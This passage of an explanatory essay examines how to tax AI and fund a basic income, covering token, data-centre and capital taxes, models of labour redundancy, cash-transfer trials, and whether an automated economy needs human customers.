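| Lost payroll tax when AI replaces staff | A tax on companies' AI use, or on AI profits above a threshold | An AI system has no salary to tax, and companies can build their own AI to avoid a tax on purchases |
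| Data centres' use of power and water | A charge per kilowatt-hour or gallon | Operators can move, and a gallon matters more in a dry region |
| Too little competition | A tax on rents | Rents are hard to tell from ordinary profits |
| Risks from very large models | A tax on excess profits | It treats good and bad uses alike |
| Loss of privacy, discrimination | None | A price implies that some amount of the harm is acceptable |

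Small choices about what to tax can change what companies do. Utilities build power lines for the demand they forecast, and households may end up covering the cost if a data centre uses less than it reserved. A charge on reserved capacity addresses this problem in a way that a tax on electricity use does not. Regulators in Ohio now make large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia, by contrast, has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

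A charge on water, like a token tax meant to save jobs, raises less revenue the better it works. Taxes on rents and excess profits are therefore the ones in the table that could best help fund a basic income.

A tax specific to AI also has to define AI. A company that adapts somebody else's model may or may not count as a developer, and any size threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' marketing to decide, so a company that advertises an AI product would pay the tax. This would discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but a company facing a large bill could stop mentioning AI in its advertisements.

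### The money may move from software to hardware

A tax on developers could also lose its base even as AI becomes more important. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue that AI software will earn a falling share of income because it will be so abundant. They expect most income to go to the owners of physical capital, because it will stay scarce. This includes chips and robots, but also ordinary machines and buildings.

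Their model has two main ingredients. One is physical capital, K, called hardware below. The other is cognitive input, S, the thinking that directs the hardware, which people or AI can supply. Each is of limited use without the other, like trucks and drivers. One version of the model is

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ),

where Y is output and α (alpha) is the weight on hardware. The exponent θ (theta) is negative, which means that more of one ingredient cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. With equal weights and θ = −1, the formula simplifies to

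Y = 2KS ÷ (K + S).

If each ingredient earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, hardware's share of income is S ÷ (K + S). In one example, hardware stays fixed at 1 while AI supplies all the cognitive input, which rises from 1 to 9.

| | Cognitive input of 1 | Cognitive input of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.8 |
| Income of hardware owners | 0.5 (50 per cent) | 1.62 (90 per cent) |
| Income of AI software | 0.5 (50 per cent) | 0.18 (10 per cent) |
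| Price of one unit of cognitive input | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Revenue from a 10 per cent tax on AI software | 0.05 | 0.018 |

AI does nine times as much work but earns little more than a third of what it did before, because its price has fallen by 96 per cent. Revenue from the token tax has fallen from 5 per cent of output to 1 per cent. As cognitive input grows further, output approaches 2, hardware's share approaches 100 per cent and the tax raises almost nothing.

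This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that cognitive input keeps growing faster than hardware. If hardware had also grown ninefold, the shares would have stayed at 50 per cent each. The paper is not entirely consistent, because it also assumes that hardware and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, which would hold the shares roughly constant.

The second assumption is that θ is negative. If θ were 0.5, software could largely make up for a lack of hardware, and the same ninefold increase would cut hardware's share from 50 to 25 per cent. A negative value seems more plausible for an economy that still has to move, build and grow things, but the paper does not estimate θ.

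Growiec and colleagues allow that AI's share of income may rise sharply for a time before a shortage of hardware holds back output. A token tax might therefore raise a lot of revenue in the early years, then less just as more people came to depend on it.

They would rather tax the capital itself, or spread its ownership, and pay out the proceeds in step with capital income. But they do not settle how savers would react, which is what worries Korinek and Lockwood. If hardware is the bottleneck, a tax that discourages people from building it slows the whole economy. While chips are in short supply, their owners may earn rents, which a government can safely tax. As new factories catch up with demand, more of that income becomes a normal return on investment.

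Land is a safer target because it cannot be moved and taxing it does not reduce its supply. However, the paper cites an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share has long been fairly flat. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes another option, in which governments cap the production of robots and computing power and auction permits to build them. Buyers would pay before they built anything, which makes the charge hard to dodge, and the money would go to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

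A broad consumption tax has an advantage here because it does not require guessing which owners will get rich. It taxes people when they spend their money, whether they made it in software or hardware.

### When a few developers keep control

The shift to hardware also depends on competition. Growiec and colleagues assume that each ingredient earns at least roughly what it contributes, and they leave markups out of the model.

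Suppose instead that one developer controls all the AI in the example. It can supply up to nine units at no cost but must charge every customer the same price. It would earn the most, 0.5, by selling only one unit, compared with 0.18 from selling all nine, so it would hold back the other eight. Half of all income would still go to software and the tax would keep its base, but output would stay at 1 when it could have been 1.8.

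Real developers can charge different customers different prices, so they would have less reason to limit supply and could keep even more of the gains. But they also have rivals, some of which give their models away. In Nayebi's model, about five competing firms were enough to remove most of the extra profit.

### When the developer is abroad

Wossnig assumes nearly the opposite about where the profit ends up. In that simulation, anyone can rent similar chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware. A trained model and a trusted brand are much harder to copy, so their owner, which for most countries is a foreign company, can keep charging more than the service costs to provide.

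Wossnig's main example is Britain. A British business pays an American developer a licence fee and deducts it as a cost, so the profit appears abroad and British corporate tax doesn't reach it. In the simulation, about 13 per cent of British output leaves the country this way every year. The table shows what different taxes would collect and how much of Britain's capital foreigners would eventually own.

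| Tax | Collected, per cent of output | Foreign-owned capital, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0 | 69 |
| 15 per cent of the income from robots | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10 per cent of AI revenue earned in Britain | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30 per cent of licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |

The tax on robots raises the least because it falls on hardware, where competition has removed most of the profit. The levy on AI revenue and the tax on licence fees both reach the developer's markup. They also reduce foreign ownership, because they leave the developer with less money to buy British companies. (The rates differ, so the table does not show which tax is best at a given rate, and 30 per cent is more than most tax treaties allow.)

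The ownership figures assume that the developer reinvests all its British profit in Britain. If it took the profit out as goods, foreign ownership would fall to zero, but British output would be at least a quarter lower.

More importantly, Wossnig assumes the size of the markup. Growiec and colleagues assume that software earns roughly what it adds, and so find that its share vanishes. The papers give opposite advice about taxing AI revenue largely because they make different assumptions about who will be able to charge high prices, which neither measures. If free models catch up with the best paid models, the government also has almost nothing to tax in Wossnig's simulation.

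The largest AI developers and many of their shareholders are in the United States, so the profit stays there and makes its owners richer. The US government can reach it with ordinary taxes on dividends, capital gains or wealth, but a British wealth tax could not reach an owner in San Francisco.

### Would developers or their customers leave?

According to Wossnig, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that an American AI tax would mainly make foreign models more attractive while creating a system for monitoring how people use AI. He is right about foreign models if the tax falls on American developers. A company in Texas could avoid the tax by switching to a Chinese model, and customers abroad would have a reason to do the same.

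This objection is much weaker against a tax on AI sold to American customers, wherever the seller is. The Texan company would then pay the same tax on a Chinese model as on an American one, and American developers could export without paying it. Value-added taxes already treat imports and exports this way. In Wossnig's simulation, moving most of the servers out of Britain does not change how much the levy on AI revenue raises, because the customers are still in Britain.

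Developers can also avoid the tax by routing sales through a subsidiary in a low-tax country, so that less of the income appears where the customers are. When Wossnig allows for this, the revenue from a full set of British taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Developers might also offer less AI in a country that taxes it heavily. When Wossnig includes this response, output falls by about a fifth, but revenue keeps rising as the tax rate increases to 40 per cent, the highest rate tested. However, Wossnig caps the damage the tax can do each year, so the result doesn't rule out a rate at which revenue would start to fall.

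Luckey's worry about monitoring is harder to answer. A company that runs a free model on its own computers buys nothing a government could tax. To charge it for replacing staff, as Casar's bill would, officials would need to know what was running on the computers and why the staff had left. They wouldn't need to know either to tax the company's final products.

Taxes on hardware and profits are the easiest to escape by moving. If one country taxes data centres at 20 per cent and its neighbour taxes them at 10, developers have a reason to build in the neighbouring country. The first country then has to match the lower rate or lose the revenue, and the neighbour has a reason to cut again. Governments might all prefer a shared rate of 20 per cent, but none can establish it alone. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that a basic income funded by taxes on capital would probably need international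 coordination, and Faivre and Cen argue the same about taxes on data centres.

Recent experience with digital taxes is discouraging. Several countries taxed the local revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, and the United States treated this as discrimination and threatened tariffs. By June 2026 Canada had repealed its tax, India had dropped a similar levy and Italy had agreed to reform its own, according to Wossnig. A country that imports its AI can tax it and risk American retaliation, support free models, or let the profits leave untaxed. Free models would keep more of the gains at home through lower prices but leave little to tax.

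## Would people's work still be worth paying for?

AI will probably take over many jobs, but people who lose one job can usually find another at some wage. Premise 1 depends on whether they could live on that wage.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, distinguish two ways in which it might be too low. Labour is strongly redundant when machines can do every task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. It is weakly redundant when the market wage is below that cost, even if some tasks still need people. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds, so weak redundancy means that

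value one more worker adds to output < cost of keeping that worker alive.

Korinek and Juelfs imagine machines that need somebody to press the on-switch every morning. The machines can't run without that worker, so labour is still essential. But a second worker adds nothing, and if thousands of people apply for the job, they will undercut one another until it pays almost nothing.

Strong redundancy depends on the price of machines, which caps the wage for the same work. Suppose a claims handler needs $15,000 a year to live and the machine that could replace her costs $60,000. If the machine's cost halves every two years, roughly the pace at which computer chips have improved, it will match her living costs after four years. In Korinek and Juelfs' more extreme example, the machine starts at $1 billion and subsistence costs $1,000, yet the fall still takes only about 40 years. Machines may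 also reduce living costs by making food and clothes more cheaply, so labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than those costs.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Imagine that in a day a robot can pack 100 boxes or clean 20 rooms, while a person can pack 10 boxes or clean 10 rooms. The robot is better at both, but it gives up packing five boxes for every room it cleans. A person gives up only one, so it makes sense for people to do the cleaning.

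The person therefore has a job, but it may not pay enough to live on. A robot could do her ten rooms in half a day. If a robot costs $20 a day, nobody will pay her more than $10 for them, and if the cost falls to $2, nobody will pay her more than $1. Trade theorists work out how best to use a given set of workers and, as Korinek and Juelfs point out, do not usually ask whether those workers produce enough to cover their living costs. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

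Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. In that model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace people's work. Computing power has other uses, so this value need not fall. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero as computing power grows. If a person's work is worth one unit of computing power and there are nine units per person, labour receives a tenth of all income. If computing power grows to 999 units per person and pay stays the same, labour's share falls to a thousandth.

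Whether people's work would still be worth paying for depends largely on whether computing power keeps its value as it becomes plentiful. Restrepo assumes that each extra unit of computing power eventually adds as much output as the one before. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of hardware, pay would have fallen by 96 per cent for people selling the same kind of thinking as AI.

### When some tasks still need people

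Wages can rise sharply if AI automates only part of a process. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes a $50 assessment and a $100 surveyor's visit, and insurers are willing to pay $150 for the two. If AI cuts the cost of the assessment to $1, insurers can afford to pay up to $149 for the visit. If surveyors are scarce, competition between insurers will push the fee toward $149.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes an extreme version of this case, in which AI always remains a tool that needs a human user. AI's share of income then falls towards zero, and people receive all income that does not go to the owners of physical capital. Korinek and Juelfs also cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which machines keep taking over a constant fraction of people's tasks, yet wages grow indefinitely because people remain essential for the rest.

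The surveyors do well only while they are scarce. If enough dismissed claims handlers retrain as surveyors, the fee will fall again, possibly below what a surveyor needs to live on. AI may also learn to survey roofs. Restrepo expects growing computing power to automate every task that would otherwise hold back growth. People would then be left with work the economy could do without.

### What has happened to jobs so far

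AI seems to have reduced openings for less experienced workers, but wages are still far above subsistence. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) examines job advertisements from 1,784 American listed companies. It estimates each company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, by measuring how the company's share price moved when the use of agents grew faster or slower.

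Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, growth in job advertisements was 2.1 per cent lower over the next six months and 3.2 per cent lower over nine. The six-month gap was 4.7 per cent after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, in September 2025. Companies cut back mainly on non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

Share prices are an indirect measure, although the more exposed companies were also more likely to mention AI agents in later official filings. A bigger limitation is that the study compares companies with one another, because workers the exposed companies did not hire may have found jobs elsewhere.

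Studies of employment have produced mixed results. Borri and colleagues cite payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found weaker job growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had spread quickly but had little effect on earnings or recorded hours, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). That finding may already be out of date, because agents accounted for 77 per cent of the tokens in Borri and colleagues' data in September 2026, up from less than 9 per cent a year earlier.

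### Jobs for which customers want a person

Some jobs could survive even if machines did them better and more cheaply. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because another person was involved.

Imas's *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks. The technology to replace its baristas has existed for years, and the company automated more of their work to save money. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. In the version of the essay hosted by MIT FutureTech, Starbucks's chief executive partly credits handwritten notes on cups for customers staying longer, but also credits ceramic cups and better seats. The example shows that a company can automate more than its customers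 want, but those customers could still afford service.

Korinek and Juelfs set three conditions for such jobs to last. Customers must be able to tell a person from a machine. They must still prefer the person when the machine does the job as well or better. And they must have enough income to pay.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether customers can tell if a person helped make a product and whether they care. Their three studies had 1,025 participants, some of whom designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, an AI model gave the same agent a single instruction without human help. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each game, knowing that they might have to pay it.

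In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games people had designed. In a later study, game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals did better than amateurs but still lost to the AI, though both groups had expected to win.

Buyers could not tell whether a person or an AI had designed a game. On average, they put the chance that a person had designed it at 59 per cent when an AI had and 58 per cent when a person had. Telling them who the designer was made no clear difference to earnings. The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's games when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help people's games either.

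This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a "human-made" label will protect their job. Still, a game played for a minute is a weak test of the relational sector. The buyers never met the designers, and an AI agent had written the code for all the games. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between maker and buyer might matter more than a label. A patient may care much more about having a human nurse than a player cares about having a human game designer.

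When customers care whether a person did the work, sellers have a reason to pass off machine work as human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) therefore calls for ways to verify human work. An illustrator who works online might need a certificate, but a nurse wouldn't, because patients can see who is caring for them.

### Who would pay for human work?

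Even customers who strongly prefer human service need money to buy it. Someone who prefers a human barista but has lost her wages will drink coffee from a machine. A basic income could therefore support paid work as well as replace it.

Suppose that machines make everything except human services. People have no income apart from a payment of $12,000 a year and what they earn by serving one another, and they spend a quarter of their income on human services. The payment leads to $3,000 of earnings per person. People spend a quarter of those earnings on human services too, which adds another $750, and so on. Altogether, average earnings come to

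$12,000 × 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = $4,000.

If people spent half their income on human services, they would each earn $12,000 from providing them, the same amount as the payment. Without the payment, they would earn nothing. They could still trade services such as haircuts with one another, but they would have no money to buy food from the owners of the machines.

Those owners might also hire people. The tax takes money from them, so it increases demand for human work only if recipients spend a larger share of that money on human work than the owners would have. An owner who puts nearly everything into new data centres would probably have spent less on human work than recipients do, but one who employs household staff might have spent more.

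In the example, the $4,000 depends entirely on the payment. If the government halved the payment, people's earnings would halve as well. Human services could give people something useful to do and somewhat more money, but not a source of income to fall back on if the government stopped paying. (Whether the machines' owners need human customers is a separate question.)

A basic income can also raise wages by allowing people to work less. Korinek and Juelfs show that people with more income from other sources work fewer hours, so employers have to pay more for each hour. When labour is only weakly redundant, this could lift the wage back above subsistence. If most applicants for the on-switch job can live without it, whoever takes it can ask for higher pay. When labour is strongly redundant, this wouldn't work, because an employer who had to pay a living wage would buy a machine instead.

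### What cash trials found about work

Several trials have measured how much less people work when they receive regular, unconditional payments. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers the OpenResearch study in Texas and Illinois. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues ran a trial in Germany, described in *Basic income and labor supply* (2025). The Finnish government also organised a trial, described by its Ministry of Social Affairs and Health.

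| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Labour market participation 4.1 percentage points lower; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40, none unemployed at the start | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
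| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | No change in the first year; 6 more days of work in the second |

In the American trial, a comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Recipients' partners also worked less, and the household's other income fell by about 28 cents for each dollar of payment. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. It was mainly younger people who worked less. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, while those over 30 showed no significant change.

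The German and American results may be closer than they look. Bernhard and colleagues studied so few recipients that they could rule out only changes in employment of more than 5 percentage points, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American one.

The Finnish trial instead tested a stronger incentive to work. The basic income replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*), so recipients were hardly richer, but they could keep the payment if they found a job. They still worked no more than other unemployed people in the first year. In the second year they worked six more days, but the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* cautions against drawing conclusions from that difference.

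These trials do not support the fear that most recipients would stop working. But they all took place in economies where employers still wanted to hire. They measured whether people want to work when they have some other income, whereas after full automation the problem would be that few employers wanted to hire them. An American recipient who quit could look for another job at the usual wage, and had good reason to, because the payments lasted only three years.

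The trials were also too small to affect wages or prices. Bernhard and colleagues point out that 107 people in a country of more than 80 million cannot change the number of jobs, and that the effects of a national scheme are harder to predict. Private donors paid for the German trial, so it didn't raise anyone's taxes.

Alaska comes closer to a permanent payment for everyone, since it pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. Bernhard and colleagues cite Jones and Marinescu, who found no effect on overall employment and a 1.8 percentage point rise in part-time work. But the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on.

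### Should people have to work for the payment?

A government could pay only people who work, look for work or do something useful in the community. It has a financial incentive to set this condition as long as wages provide much of its revenue. In the German trial, the government lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no loss. Automation weakens the incentive to require work, because people whose work is worth little pay little tax on it.

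Korinek and Juelfs would let the least productive workers stop working first, because the economy loses the least output when they do. Most welfare systems with work requirements do the opposite. Anyone who enjoys a job enough could keep doing it on a basic income, even unpaid.

Korinek and Juelfs think payments should depend on work only when people's own choices about work lead to bad results. A person's work may benefit others, for example by maintaining social ties or political stability. People may also underestimate what they gain from working, such as company or a structure to the day. In their model, the ideal payment on top of the wage equals the sum of these overlooked benefits. If an hour of work in a community café is worth $5 to the neighbours and $3 more to the worker than she realises, the government should add $8 to her pay for that hour.

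The sum can also be negative. People who work long hours to gain status push others down the ranking, and some would be happier if they spent more time with their families. Officials would have to estimate these effects for millions of people who disagree about what work is good for. A rule that everyone must work 20 hours a week would be wrong for many of them.

Attaching conditions to benefits can also weaken workers' position. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner argue that someone who would lose her benefits along with her job finds it harder to demand better pay or resist abuse. An unconditional payment makes it easier to leave. They accept that cash alone does not provide meaning or social contact, and would also guarantee a job to anyone who wants one.

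People may be able to get these things without a job. Korinek and Juelfs note that unemployment tends to make people of working age unhappy, while retirement makes people happier on average. Retired people can feel that they have earned their rest, and they have customs and institutions that help fill their days. Korinek and Juelfs think governments may need to support jobs for those who want them until everyone else has something similar. If labour does become redundant in the long run, they favour a basic income with no duty to work.

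## Does an automated economy need human customers?

Many people expect businesses to accept a basic income out of self-interest, because firms that replace all their workers would have nobody left to sell to. If that were right, firms would need people on a basic income as customers, whereas premise 3 claims only that they would be customers worth serving.

The technology writer Martin Ford retells a well-known story in which Henry Ford II, the head of the car company, shows the union leader Walter Reuther around a newly automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther replies, "Henry, how are you going to get them to buy your cars?" (Advisor Perspectives, *Robos Are Taking Away Our Jobs and It's Not Just Advisors*, 2017). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made much the same point to Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025,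 according to The National (2025). *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) also makes this point and presents basic income as one possible way to keep up demand when jobs no longer do.

Martin Ford made this argument more fully in The Fiscal Times' *Why Robots Are Worse for the Economy Than You Think* (2013). Businesses buy things only to produce something else, he argued, so every chain of purchases must end with a person or a government that wants the product for its own sake. A robot in a car factory uses electricity and spare parts, but its owner will switch it off if nobody buys cars. Once automation has eliminated most wages, firms lose their customers and investors stop backing new products. Ford proposed a guaranteed minimum income, funded partly by higher taxes on the robots' owners.

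### Buyers who are not people

Korinek and Juelfs call this argument a fallacy. They agree that someone or something has to buy what the economy produces. But people can pay with money they did not earn by working, and the buyer need not be a person.

An economy can lose its mass market and still have customers, because shareholders, landlords and pensioners already buy things without wages. If dismissed workers stop buying family cars and shareholders spend the same amount on yachts, carmakers shrink and shipyards grow. Ford may well be right, then, that the mass market would suffer.

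It is harder to see how an economy could work with no human buyers. Ford's account of business purchases is correct for the steel in a car, which statisticians count only once, as part of the car's price. But a new factory robot lasts for years, so it counts as investment, which is a separate part of GDP. In a forum comment, Ford replied that businesses invest only because they expect to sell to consumers later. That is mostly true today, but machines can also build other machines, which can then build more.

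Imagine an economy of 100 machines that mine ore, generate power and build copies of themselves. Each machine lasts a year and builds 1.2 new ones, all of which do the same work. There are 120 machines after one year, 144 after two and about 9,500 after 25. The economy grows by 20 per cent a year, although nobody in it consumes anything. It still has enough buyers, because the chip company spends everything it earns on steel and power, and the steel and power companies spend everything they earn on chips.

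Now suppose a government takes 5 per cent of each year's output and gives it to people, who use it up. Each machine then adds only 1.14 machines to the next year's stock, and growth falls to 14 per cent. After 25 years the economy is 26 times its original size, when it could have been 95 times. People's spending does not keep this economy going, as Ford's argument would suggest. It slows it down. (That is hardly a reason to refuse the payment, since growth that benefits nobody has little to recommend it.)

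Real machines would run short of land, ore and energy, so each would eventually produce fewer than 1.2 others. If the number fell to one, growth would stop, but the machines could keep replacing themselves without any consumers. Korinek and Juelfs note that such an economy would have to retool, for example by replacing farms with server farms, but they know of no economic law that rules it out.

Human owners would have little reason to run their companies this way forever, because they would never get anything out of them. But cousin_it (2026) argues in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* that a company might still put growth first. Lions would eat surplus food, but nobody feeds them to keep farms in business, because they give too little in return. An AI-run company can offer useful work or goods in exchange for what it consumes, while an unemployed person may have nothing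 to offer. Companies that reinvest everything would also outgrow those that pay their profits out to people. cousin_it thinks such a world is our most likely future. The machine example shows only that it is possible, but that is enough to refute the claim that firms must keep people supplied with money.

### A slump along the way

Even if the economy can eventually manage without most of its human customers, losing them quickly could cause a slump, because businesses that serve people, such as bakeries, cannot quickly switch to other work, such as running data centres.

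When an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers and saves $5 million a year, local shops lose most of what the handlers used to spend. If the insurer's shareholders save their extra profit and someone borrows it to build a data centre, construction firms gain roughly the sales that the shops lose. But firms may not want to borrow while their own sales are falling. If they don't, total spending drops, and shops dismiss staff whom AI could not have replaced.

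A basic income would help in such a slump because most recipients would spend the money quickly. A one-off payment or lower interest rates would also help. Such support is needed only until investment and owners' spending catch up, whereas a basic income is supposed to continue.

### Why firms ignore the sales they destroy

Firms that see a slump coming might be expected to stop dismissing their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they would carry on. Their model has several identical firms in one industry, whose workers spend part of their wages on what the industry makes. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the industry loses sales worth

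λ × (1 − η) × w,

where w is the wage, λ (lambda) is the share of their income that workers spend in the industry, and η (eta) is the share of the lost wage that a new job or benefits replace. The lost sales fall equally on all the firms.

Suppose an industry has ten firms with equal shares of sales, and the wage is $60,000. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income in the industry, and a dismissed worker recovers a quarter of her wage. The industry then loses 0.8 × 0.75 × $60,000 = $36,000 in sales for each worker it replaces. If AI does the same job for $30,000, replacing a worker saves her employer $30,000 and reduces its own sales by only $3,600, but the ten firms together lose more in sales than the employer saves.

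| Per worker replaced | For the firm that does it | For all ten firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Lost sales | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| Result | $26,400 gain | $6,000 loss |

Each firm gains by replacing its workers whatever the other nine do, so all ten do it and all ten end up worse off. A monopolist would bear the whole $36,000 and keep its staff. The more firms there are, the less of the damage each one feels. They could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none could easily check how its rivals were using AI. (In the full model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may replace too many workers without replacing all of them.)

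Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax a firm for each job it automates by the amount its rivals lose in sales, which is $32,400 in the example. The tax turns the firm's $26,400 gain into a $6,000 loss, the same as the industry's, so the firm keeps the worker. If AI cost only $10,000, a firm would still replace the worker and pay the tax, and the ten firms together would also gain.

A basic income has no such effect in the model. If it adds $1 million to a firm's sales, the firm receives that million whether or not it dismisses anyone, so it still gains $26,400 by replacing a worker. A basic income could even make matters worse, because higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage. Taxing profits doesn't help either. A 50 per cent tax would cut the gain to $13,200, but replacing the worker would still be profitable.

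A basic income funded by taxing profits would therefore leave the trap in place. A token tax would act more like a tax on automation, because it makes AI more expensive to use, but the rates currently proposed are far too low. Even if developers passed all of it on to customers, a 3 per cent token tax would add only $900 to the cost of replacing a worker, compared with the $32,400 needed in the example.

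### Does the model treat basic income fairly?

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the paper assumes its conclusion. The paper models a basic income as a fixed addition to spending, which by definition cannot change what a firm gains by dismissing a worker. He argues that a secure income would also raise η, because people could afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that wage insurance and severance pay raise η, and they warn against reading their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income.

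They are right about the direct effect. In the example, a dismissed worker's income falls from $60,000 to $15,000 without a basic income, and from $72,000 to $27,000 with a basic income of $12,000. The basic income leaves her much better off, but she still loses $45,000, so her spending in the industry falls by the same amount in both cases. Severance pay would reduce this loss because she receives it only if she loses her job.

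The indirect effect that Santens describes depends on what people do with the money. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since recipients in the American cash trial did not find better jobs.

Santens argues more convincingly that the tax and the basic income work together, because one raises the money and the other distributes it. The paper also calls them complements. The disagreement is over the purpose of the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want it to slow automation, while Santens wants automation to go as fast as it safely can and everyone to share in the proceeds. He thinks automation is usually good and that the harm comes from requiring people to have a job to get an income.

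The trap is also much milder than the collapse Martin Ford feared. In the basic version of the model, firms produce as many goods after the layoffs as before and sell them all, but prices and profits fall.

Even the fall in profits depends on treating money as lost once it leaves the industry. The calculation drops both the $30,000 that a firm pays for AI and the owners' profits, although other industries would presumably receive some of that money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks if owners spend part of their profits in the industry, though this would not remove it in the example above. They also argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in the others, but this is true only to the extent that nobody else spends what the firms have saved.

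The trap may not last, either. As the cost of AI approaches zero, the saving per worker approaches the full wage of $60,000, which is more than the $36,000 of lost sales. If the AI were also easy to install, owners as a group would gain by replacing everyone, despite the lost customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a vulnerability and do not claim the economy is already in it. The sign of it would be falling profits during mass layoffs.

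### When owners might want a basic income

Some owners might still support a basic income if each extra customer brought them enough profit. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) describes an economy in which people buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old method. A modern method costs less per unit, but it belongs to a single owner and needs the same number of skilled staff however much the owner sells.

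AI then replaces the skilled teams. Every owner saves on staff, but the middle class that bought the more luxurious goods disappears, so the makers of those goods lose their market.

Suppose each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make, and everyone still earns $120 from unskilled work. People can afford the first 12 goods. A 40 per cent tax on profits, paid out equally, would give each person another $30.

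| Per person | No tax | 40 per cent tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $0 | $30 |
| Number of goods bought | 12 | 15 |
| Owner's profit on each of goods 1 to 12, after tax | $5 | $3 |
| Owner's profit on each of goods 13 to 15, after tax | $0 | $3 |
| All owners' profits, after tax | $60 | $45 |

The owner of good 15 wants exactly this tax, because people couldn't afford the good at any lower rate. The owner of good 5 would sell to everyone even without the tax, so wants none. Together, the owners lose $15 per person, because they get the $30 they pay in tax back in extra sales but spend $15 making the extra goods.

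Saint-Paul assumes owners control the government, so the outcome depends on which owners have the most influence. If the maker of a luxury can set policy alone, it chooses a basic income just large enough for people to buy its product. If the government cannot collect that much tax, it may prefer to restrict AI and keep the skilled middle class employed. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities outbid the rest and there is no basic income.

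The support for a basic income depends on increasing returns to scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as sales rise. An AI model that costs $1 billion to train costs $1,000 per user if it has a million users, but only $10 if it has 100 million. The owner must also face little competition, so that the price stays above the cost of serving one more person. If costs did not fall with scale and anyone could enter the market, competition would push the price down to cost. An extra customer would then bring no profit, so no owner would pay a tax to create one.

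Saint-Paul's model also leaves out the machine economy. All its goods are for people, and the owners are so few that their purchases hardly matter. An AI developer that could sell to robot makers and mining companies might cover its training costs without a mass market of people.

### People as savers

People could matter to an automating economy for a while because they save. Someone has to finance the data centres and robots, and part of the money comes from wages, for example through pension contributions. In Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, the economy reaches "breakaway" when

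savings out of income from capital and AI ≥ the investment needed to maintain and extend automation.

Before that point automation may depend on workers' savings, and firms that replace workers too quickly can undermine their own source of finance.

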